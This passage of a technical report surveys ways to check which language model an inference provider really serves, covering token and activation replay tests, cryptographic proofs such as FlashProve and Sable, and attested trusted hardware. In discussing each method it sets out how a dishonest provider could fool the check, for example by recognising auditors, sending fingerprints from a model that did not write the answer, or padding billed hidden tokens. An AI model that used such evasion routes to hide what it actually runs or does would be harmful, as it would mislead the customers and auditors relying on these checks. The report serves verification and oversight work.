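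That figure covers all possible thresholds, including ones that would accuse many honest providers. The table gives AUC for the same model when the false-alarm rate must stay below 1%, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing:

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
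| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier results | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method needs only a thousand tokens, a page or two of text, to catch a 4-bit copy. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it also detects 8-bit weights, which text-only tests often miss, within a few thousand tokens. It missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from two kinds of processor and varied too much from one another. When the verifier and provider had the same hardware and software, it detected that change within a few thousand tokens too.

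The results depend more on the choice of honest runs than the table suggests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, full-precision weights run in a different software package, Hugging Face's, had a slightly higher average score (0.06) than the 4-bit copy (0.05), again not counting tokens that the verifier's copy would have discarded. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main results for this model because they judged its behaviour too different to count as noise. That is defensible, but a provider using the package honestly could fail the test, so a contract would have to specify which software counts as the reference.

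They also simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates. The method detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging hid the top-2 version, but a score that counted only the most extreme deviations separated faulty from honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

The shared seed makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can only measure how probable the provider's text is under the claimed model. A provider running a 4-bit copy can adjust the temperature until the average probability looks right. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, this made the simpler measure almost as unreliable as guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy. The customer should choose the seed, because a provider that chose it afterwards might search for one that suited its answer.

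Many providers don't offer a suitable seed setting or publish their sampling code, but the verifier needs neither at temperature zero, because the right token is the one with the highest logit. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens each. Groq's score fell between those of the team's own full-precision copy and a copy that stored earlier results in 8 bits, which fits Groq's advertised set-up. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its score was close to that of an 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

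This check can already find honest mistakes at little cost, but a dishonest provider could pass it by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. The study also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. To replay that process, a verifier would need a record of how the software chose each token.

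### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

When the served model and the trusted copy pick the same token, the match gives little information about whether they are the same model. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token, differ measurably between different models even when the tokens match. Storing all the activations takes too much space, because the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces 262 kilobytes of them per 32 tokens.

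*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the data a provider sends to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Once in each 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest of the 4,096 values in the final layer, because rounding mostly disturbs small values. More than 2,000 tokens into an answer, 99.5% of the exponents among the top 128 matched on recomputation, against 91.5% among all 4,096. The provider then treats each value and its position as a point, finds a polynomial in whole-number arithmetic that passes through all 128 points, and sends only the coefficients. Each coefficient takes 2 bytes, whereas a value and its position would take 6.

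The verifier reruns the text, computes its own top 128 values and compares them with those the polynomial gives. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Hidden additions to the prompt, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and different models produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight changes to the prompt or weights to be harder to detect.

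Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, instead compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. The provider and verifier generate the same matrix from a shared seed, and each ends up with a short list of numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the two lists are far apart, the original activations probably were too. Four tokens were enough to separate a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B perfectly from the original at under 1% false alarms.

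Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token, and TOPLOC 0.56, to detect 8-bit storage of earlier results with an AUC of 0.999 on matching hardware. When the provider used an older processor, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC 32. These are small amounts of data compared with the computing involved. The greater obstacle is that the provider must change its software to record and send the fingerprints, whereas Token-DiFR works from the text and the seed.

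### What a match shows

A matching fingerprint shows that the genuine model produces these activations when given this text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large model once, and send the large model's fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this, and Activation-DiFR has the same limitation.

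Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider gains little from this cheat because it still has to run the full model. But processing a finished text is several times as fast as generating one, so the provider would still save something. Having to run the full model would not deter an operator that wanted to insert its own wording and didn't care about cost.

Token-DiFR closes most of this gap by checking the choice of each token. If a smaller model produces exactly the tokens the genuine model would have picked with that seed, the customer still gets the right answer. Because the check allows some tolerance, a batch may pass even if some of its answers would fail on their own. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes and note that a result at that size applies to the batch as a whole. An agency defending one disputed summary would need to replay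 that summary, which might be too short to reveal a quantized copy.

### Would it have caught Anthropic's 2025 bugs?

Claude's routing fault was one of three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025. The second, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed.

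Replaying a random sample of answers would probably have exposed the second and third bugs. A Thai word in an English sentence would have received a very high score, and so would many tokens chosen after the bug dropped the most likely candidate. Because the errors were rare, the verifier would have had to check extreme scores as well as averages. Whether replaying would have exposed the routing fault depends on how far the misconfigured servers' logits departed from normal, which Anthropic did not publish.

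To find such bugs, the verifier's system must be somewhat independent of the provider's. The third bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and could appear or disappear depending on unrelated operations. The faulty routine gave correct results on ordinary CPUs. A verifier that copied the provider's chips, compiler and batch size exactly might have reproduced the error and reported a perfect match. Exact recomputation can prove that a provider ran the software it described, but that software may still contain bugs.

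Only Anthropic, or someone it trusted with Claude's weights, could have run the replay. The company has some interest in the technique, since one of its employees, Keri Warr, co-authored *DiFR*. An automated replay could report scores without anyone reading the conversations, which would ease the privacy problem.

### Developers that check their hosts

The developer of an open model can use its own service as the reference for checking other hosts. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, began publishing such comparisons after complaints about hosts of Kimi K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and, without recomputing any answers, measures how often the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's service and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

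In the results of 15 November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's own service agreed with itself only 76% of the time on average by this measure. The company therefore accepted any score above 73%. Novita scored 72.22% and Chutes 68.10%. Novita's shortfall is too small to mean much. For an earlier K2 model, the threshold was 80% and Nebius scored 50.60%, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

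The share of correctly formatted tool calls varied widely even among hosts that passed the first check. On the earlier model, 100% of Moonshot's tool calls were valid, against 71.96% of Together's. The rates for the free serving packages vLLM and SGLang were only 76% and 73.13%, which suggests faulty software more than cost cutting. One cause was that the hosts' set-ups lacked a step that Moonshot's service performs, renaming the identifiers of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one engineer used the benchmark to debug vLLM's handling of Kimi K2.

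*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a wider set of six checks that Moonshot AI released with Kimi K2.6. One uses long mathematical answers to reveal quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models for testing before a release, and it plans a public leaderboard.

Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the results alongside a recommendation of the company's official service. Moonshot has published its test program and half of the test requests, so a host can at least repeat part of the comparison.

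### Who can hold the copy when weights are secret

Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC all require the model's weights. For a closed model, the easiest arrangement is for the developer to replay its own traffic. That would help it find bugs, but customers would still have to trust what it reports. An outside auditor with a copy of the weights could provide stronger evidence by replaying sampled requests. The developer might well refuse to share a copy, because each extra copy could be stolen.

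*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for the customer to rerun a closed model without seeing it. The provider divides the computation into blocks and records the numbers at each boundary, along with hashes, short values that change if anyone alters the data. The customer picks blocks and reruns them inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates the computation. The results must match the record to within rounding error. Customers can spread the work over several environments, and checking selected blocks takes less computation than repeating the whole run.

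However, the provider both computes those hashes and supplies the weights, so the customer would still need a published commitment to the tested weights. The protected environment could then check the supplied copy against that commitment.

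## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer

Checking an answer by recomputing it requires a copy of the weights, which developers of closed models seldom share. With a cryptographic proof, the provider does the extra computation using its secret weights, and the customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

### Commit, run, prove, check

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

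y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and W is the model's weights. The seed r fixes the random choices of tokens, and the provider must not be the one to choose it. F is an exact procedure for running the model. Proving the claim takes four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to W, such as a hash of the weights. Nobody can feasibly construct a second set of weights with the same hash.
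2. The provider runs the model on the customer's request and returns the answer.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights, given this prompt and seed, produce this answer.
4. The customer runs a checking program on the commitment, prompt, answer and proof. If the provider used other weights, or somebody altered the answer on the way, the program rejects the proof, except with negligible probability.

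The provider can carry out the third step after sending the answer, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it. Anyone who keeps the four items can repeat the last step years later. An agency defending one disputed summary would find the proof more useful than a statistical test, because it applies to that particular answer.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that C is the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B. Redoing the calculation in the ordinary way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion.

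Freivalds' test, which the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, takes much less computation than recomputing AB. The checker picks a column of 4,096 random numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C equals AB, the two are equal for every r. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes 4,096² multiplications, and the test does this three times, for a total of about 50 million.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the provider claims it is C, with the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). With r = (5, 3), Br is (10, 11) and A(Br) is (32, 74), while Cr is (32, 77). The second entries differ, so the claim is false.

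The test would have missed this error only if the second number in r had been zero. For any false claim, r has some entry for which at most one value would make the test miss the error, once the other entries are fixed. If the checker draws each entry from a million possible values, a false claim passes the test with probability at most one in a million.

The provider must not know r before it commits to C, or it could construct an error that a check using r would miss. Many proof systems therefore calculate the random numbers by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far. Changing C then changes r, and the customer doesn't need to send anything.

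The customer has none of the three matrices, so Freivalds' test alone isn't enough. In Sable, the provider commits to the weights and to all the intermediate numbers. A related method, the sumcheck protocol, then reduces each claim about a whole matrix product to claims about a few values at random points. The proof works backward through the model's layers, from the answer to the prompt, and the provider settles the last claims by opening its commitments at those points.

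### Secrecy, tables and rounding

A zero-knowledge system adds random masking so that the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Without masking, every proof exposes a little of the committed data. Sable doesn't use masking, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He therefore offers Sable for open models and for auditors.

Proof systems handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers well, but a language model also has nonlinear steps, such as the softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. The usual solution is for the provider to prove that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed lookup table. In Sable, one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights takes about 700 billion lookups.

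Floating-point arithmetic causes a different problem because rounding varies between machines and batches, so the same prompt has no single correct result to prove. Sable and most earlier systems replace the model with a version that uses only integers and always gives the same output. But the proof's arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, as a clock does at twelve. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum inside the model can reach a quarter of that. If a sum passed the prime, a wrong calculation could satisfy the equations, so the system must also prove that every number stays within bounds.

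The integer version is a slightly different model. Solberg found that his integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Benchmark scores changed less, with the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge exam and a set of maths problems.

An earlier benchmark for proving time is zkLLM, a system from 2024. According to Solberg, it took under 15 minutes to prove each inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models.

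### Three systems from November 2026

That estimate was out of date within nine months. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, by Roy Rinberg and seven co-authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programmes, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. Sable, by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai, appeared the same month, as did FlashProve-Next, which despite its name is by an independent researcher, Liang Song.

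| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Proving time | about 72 to 94 times ordinary serving, per GPU | 41 to 50 times running the integer model | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Proof size | about 19 MB | about 110 to 500 MB | about 8 MB |
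| What it proves | an integer version of the model | an integer version of the model | samples of the original floating-point computation |
| Hides the weights | yes | no | by design, but the security proof is incomplete |

The time ratios have different baselines, so FlashProve's higher ratio does not mean it is slower. Solberg calculates that on an ordinary model, FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per active parameter and token. On a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times as fast as Sable.

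### What FlashProve can prove

Only one proof existed for Maverick before FlashProve, and generating it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one NVIDIA H100 processor, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Much of the speedup comes from doing work only for the weights that each token uses.

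FlashProve's speed depends on batching. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens a second in total for a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request. At those rates, a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest that FlashProve accepts, would take about a minute on its own, and a batch of 24 would take just under four minutes. That is fast enough to prove selected answers after the fact, but to prove every answer, a provider would need dozens of processors for each one that serves customers.

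Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof for each request. Checking each proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

Solberg, who is building a competing system, describes important gaps in what a FlashProve proof covers. By default, it checks only that one token is the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete one. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point at which the model stopped.

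The 1,024-token limit would also be too short for many of the agency's licence applications, because it allows only a page or two of English, including the prompt. Sable's longest test was 16 times that length.

FlashProve's integer version of Maverick starts from weights that a third party had already reduced to 4 bits. On two sets of text, its most probable token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Solberg notes that the work includes no test of how well the integer version performs tasks. If a provider served the 16-bit model, some of its honest answers would therefore not match those of the integer version, which is the one it can prove.

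### How far to trust the proof software

FlashProve's security rests on hash functions and not on a chip maker or an outside referee. Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers too.

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote proofs of three properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The properties are completeness (an honest provider's proof passes), soundness (a false claim almost never passes), and zero knowledge (the provider's proof reveals no secrets).

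These proofs apply to the protocol as written in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The release includes a slow checker written in Lean, and the faster checker meant for daily use agreed with it on every test proof. People still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the right guarantees.

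The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could break the masking and leak information about the weights. The developer bears most of this risk, so a company with valuable closed weights may be slow to use the software. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and the published measurements are for Meta's open model, not for Claude.

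### FlashProve-Next and its tolerances

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to all integer versions of models because providers don't serve them. His system leaves the live service in ordinary floating point and records its intermediate numbers. The provider later commits to that record and proves that randomly selected pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error.

The tolerance comes from a published limit on the rounding error of each kind of operation. Each piece starts from the numbers the service recorded, so errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In trials on five models, the tolerances rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces.

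Song's other tolerance is much larger. By default, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. He chose it to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, which makes almost every piece wrong. This tolerance offers little protection against deliberate tampering, since changing "approve" to "refuse" can take a single token.

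If at least half of the pieces are bad, the chance that 105 random samples are all good is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider can keep altering its data slightly until it gets a lucky selection, but even with the 2⁶⁴ attempts Song allows for, its chance of success is only about one in two trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups (work on the prompt, work on the answer, and choices of token), for a total of 315. Lowering the threshold for bad pieces from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. If someone other than the provider supplies the random seed, 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee at the 50% threshold.

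Some shortcuts would pass the checks at any setting. A provider could blank out most of the model's work on the prompt while keeping the remaining steps consistent with each other, which Song estimates could save about 70% of the computation needed to process the prompt. The effect on answer quality is unmeasured. Song excludes this trick from the guarantee on the grounds that its only use would be to defeat his system, but a provider determined to deceive would want to do that.

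The evidence for FlashProve-Next is also at a much earlier stage than FlashProve's. The main result is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Maverick. A test on a live 30-billion-parameter model covered only one part of the full statement and left the sampled weights public. Song has 696 machine-checked Lean declarations for parts of the protocol, but he says the fast version used in the main result has not yet been shown to keep secrets. The protocol also does not yet hide which type of model a provider runs. The design addresses a weakness of integer proofs, but nobody could yet rely on it for a large commercial model.

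### Proving only a random sample of requests

A provider can also save money by proving only a few of its answers, as *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proofs only after the answers arrive. The provider can't know in advance which answers it will have to prove unless it can recognise the auditor.

The provider first commits to the full-precision model and then, while serving requests, to the logits it used. For an audited request, it proves how far those logits were from the ones the full-precision model would give. This comparison runs the full-precision model on the same tokens, as Token-DiFR does. Over many requests, ordinary rounding gives a stable spread of distances. A substitute model shifts the distances, and lower precision widens their spread. The proof can come from a zero-knowledge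 system or from trusted hardware.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the bad answers, with no false alarms. Each audited request then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the same formula gives about 30,000. A large service may handle billions of requests a day, so the proofs add very little computation overall, and the prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

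Guo and colleagues assume a cost-cutting provider that cheats on at least 10% of requests and never spends extra to deceive, so an agency could learn little from the method about a provider that tampered with only a few answers. Letting any customer demand a proof after receiving an answer would help, because the provider would no longer benefit from identifying one auditor.

### Counting hidden tokens

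Guo and colleagues also cover overbilling through invented hidden tokens. They treat these tokens as extra steps added to the model, and so count the overbilling as a kind of model substitution.

CoIn, a 2025 method, checks only whether a provider has overbilled for hidden reasoning tokens, and it needs no proof of the whole computation. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and commits to all the fingerprints in a hash tree, which lets it reveal a few entries later without revealing the rest. An outside auditor compares the size of the tree with the bill and inspects a random selection of entries. Since a provider could fill the tree with junk, the auditor also uses a trained model to judge whether the selected tokens fit the surrounding reasoning and the final answer.

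That second check is based on meaning, so a provider might pass it by padding the reasoning with relevant but useless text from a cheap model. FlashProve-Next is designed to prevent this by requiring the provider's proof to cover the hidden tokens and the reported usage, although the proof only has to hold to within generous thresholds.

### Linking a test result to the committed model

A valid proof identifies the committed model but doesn't establish that the model is accurate or safe. A provider could commit to a poor model and produce a valid proof for every bad answer. The agency can apply the developer's safety report to an answer only if the commitment in the proof matches that of the checkpoint the developer tested.

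To make that link, the developer would mainly need to publish the commitment in its safety report, so that the agency could compare it with the one used to check each answer. An outside evaluator could also ask for proofs of some of its own test requests, to confirm that the version it tested matches the one on sale. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving a model's version as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It adds that developers themselves have a reason to want such proofs, which is to detect tampering by insiders.

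South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using cryptographic proofs to verify a model's test scores. The developer runs a model with secret weights on a test set, proves each output and packages the proofs as evidence that one fixed set of weights achieved the stated score. This now looks affordable for short tests. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 1,000 questions of that length would cost about $64. The proofs would not show whether the developer had picked a test that favors the model.

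Developers normally test the floating-point model, but a FlashProve or Sable proof concerns the integer version. Two models that disagree on one token in ten or fifteen could also differ in which requests they refuse, so either the developer must rerun the safety tests on the integer version or somebody must show that the difference doesn't matter.

To keep the weights secret, a provider must also replace its FlashProve commitment after about 16 million requests. Making a new one takes about 39 minutes. It would presumably have a different value even for the same weights, so the provider would have to prove that the old and new commitments are to the same weights. FlashProve-Next avoids the need for replacement by opening its commitment only inside the masked proof.

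A commitment to weights also leaves out other parts of the service. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover the model's computation for one inference but not the tools the provider runs, so a dishonest provider could invent a search result and prove that the genuine model responded to it. FlashProve-Next commits to hidden system prompts as well as weights, but its first version excludes separate safety classifiers. An agency could not tell from a proof about the weights alone whether it was using Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards.

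## Hardware that reports what it is running

Trusted hardware can report on the whole serving program, including the system prompts and safety filters that a proof about the weights alone leaves out. On a well-configured server, it reduces output by less than a fifth. However, the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

A trusted execution environment usually holds a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the server's owner can't read or alter it from outside. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, a process called attestation.

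### From the chip's key to an encrypted session

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last revised in October 2026, explains the process in unusual detail. The system runs features such as message summaries on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs). In outline, a phone and a server go through these steps:

1. AMD builds a unique secret into each processor. The processor combines this secret with its firmware version numbers to make a signing key, and AMD's certificates link that key to AMD's root key, which WhatsApp's software already knows.
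2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its firmware and the core of its operating system. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next before loading it. The virtual machine also checks a signed report from the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values, and shuts down if they don't match.
3. The phone sends a nonce, a random number for one use only. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and the new public key.
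4. The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, compares the measurements with those in an outside log, and checks the nonce and public key. Only then does it send the user's messages, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read them.

The nonce stops a provider from replaying an old report from a machine whose software has since changed, and the new key keeps it from showing a genuine report from one machine while using another to answer requests.

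The encrypted session must run all the way from the customer's computer to the protected machine. If a reseller's gateway decrypts the requests in between, the customer no longer knows which machine received them.

### Measuring weights, code and answers

The startup measurement identifies the operating system and perhaps the serving program, but servers often load the model's weights afterwards from a separate file. If the program accepts any file, the provider can load a cheaper model and still produce a valid attestation. Measuring only the weights isn't enough, because altered serving software could load the right file and then send requests elsewhere.

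Cai and colleagues describe an endpoint that measures both its serving program and the model's weights. The program is open source, so customers can read the code and work out the measurement to expect. The program then checks the hash of the weights. For an open model, anyone can compute the right hash from the download. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash, which lets customers detect a change in the weights without knowing what the weights are.

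Cai and colleagues recommend hardware attestation because a provider could evade every text-based test they tried. For instance, a provider could recognise the auditor and serve the advertised model only to them, but this fails if every customer checks an attestation before sending anything. Attestation can also detect a quantized copy, because its hash differs from the original's even when its answers are similar. However, attestation requires special hardware and a willing provider.

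An attested session convinces the customer at the time but leaves little proof for anyone else. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted session hold the same keys, so the customer could have written the transcript itself. To provide evidence about a disputed summary, the protected machine would have to sign the request and answer together with the model's hash.

### What confidential computing costs

NVIDIA calls the GPU version of this protection confidential computing. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without it. The protection reduced throughput by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates.

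Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss under load. On one H100 in Google's cloud, throughput fell 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) The wait for the first token grew by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

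Much of the slowdown in confidential mode seems to come from communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that NVIDIA's newer B200 computes at almost normal speed in this mode, but the processor has to encrypt its commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 millionths of a second to each. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands took 2.4 times as long as normal. When the software captured the whole step in advance and submitted it as a unit, it took only 1.04 times as long.

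With software adapted in this way, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200s and about 3% on eight, compared with 30% to 40% with unadapted software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and used their own patched serving software, so other providers may not get losses this small without similar work. They didn't measure how long attestation takes.

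The B200 also encrypts traffic between GPUs. Meta lists the lack of this encryption as a gap in the H100's protection. The largest models need several GPUs, so a provider can now protect these models more fully than in 2025.

### Privacy services and model identity

The best-known attested AI services are designed to keep users' data private. Attestation could also establish which model answered, but their operators mostly don't use it for that.

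Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024, runs AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log can read it. Apple publishes every production image for researchers to inspect, normally within 90 days, and the servers have no remote login that would let staff see requests. These measures protect user data, and researchers can check that the software doesn't store a user's question, but Apple does not offer the system as proof that a particular tested model answered it. An audit by EY (2026) examined how Apple sets up and certifies the servers, and expressly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

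Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) also describes a system designed for privacy, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The user's device checks a front-end server, and Google checks the model servers behind it against internal reference values. Users therefore rely on Google's own checks to confirm which model is running. Google publishes hashes of the application programs, but as of November 2025 it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing the design and preparing a public report, but its review excluded the AMD-based platform that protects part of the service.

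Meta's WhatsApp system is also meant to protect privacy, but it does more to prove which model is running. Meta submits hashes of the model weights and system prompts to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the protected machines check for proof of logging before they load either. The phone checks only a coordinating server, which then checks the model servers in the same way. Outsiders can see that Meta has logged a new version, but because Meta keeps the weights and prompts private, they can't tell which model it is or how it performed in tests.

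Meta runs a scam detector on users' phones. Meta publicly logs every version of the model before deployment and publishes the weights, so researchers can examine the model and confirm that nobody has received a special version. A company with valuable weights is unlikely to publish them, but it could log their hash and cite the same hash in its safety report.

### Signing a test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to tie a test score to a model. The developer uploads the model's weights, and an auditor uploads a test program and questions, all encrypted so that only the trusted hardware can read them. The developer therefore can't train the model on the questions, and the auditor can't copy the weights.

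The machine runs the test and produces one score. It signs the score together with hashes of the weights, test program and questions, then publishes the signed result. When the model goes into service, another protected machine checks that the weights match the published hash before it answers any prompts. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score. An agency that kept the signature for a disputed summary could show which weights produced it and how they scored on the test.

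The prototype was slow because it used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. It ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens a second and a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and 12 cents for the 16-bit model on an unprotected GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, and later measurements on H100s and B200s suggest it could be much lower.

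The design also lets a developer test a quantized copy and then serve the original, with a signed record that the copy was made from it. The test score is then weaker evidence about the model being served. In the prototype, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge exam and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, although a difference in context length explains part of the gap. An agency should require a score for the exact weights it will use.

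### Who holds the keys and who has read the code

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that certifies the chip's key. Trail of Bits, a security firm, objected in *PCC* (2024) that Apple's users get only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Google, which designs its own AI chips and provisions their keys, is in a similar position. When one company is both chip maker and provider, attestation still helps against intruders and rogue employees, but it is weak evidence of the company's own honesty.

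Using several suppliers reduces this problem. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending its system to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the components most able to leak user data relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But this puts the weights and questions on more machines, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

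Someone also has to examine the software behind the measurement. Meta's virtual machine contains a Linux operating system, GPU drivers and the serving programs, and Meta releases a new base image every week, so a thorough review would soon be out of date. Trail of Bits audited the system and rated several problems as high severity. One was that outsiders couldn't reproduce the virtual machine's software image, which made independent review harder. Two others left virtual machines open to tampering, and Meta's current design includes a check that appears to address one of them.

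Attestation can confirm that a server is running the reviewed software, but even careful reviewers miss bugs. The bug that made Claude drop its most probable token in the summer of 2025 was in software that Anthropic had meant to deploy, so an attestation would have matched. Attestation might have exposed that summer's routing fault, but only if the measurements had covered each server's configuration.

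### Physical attacks

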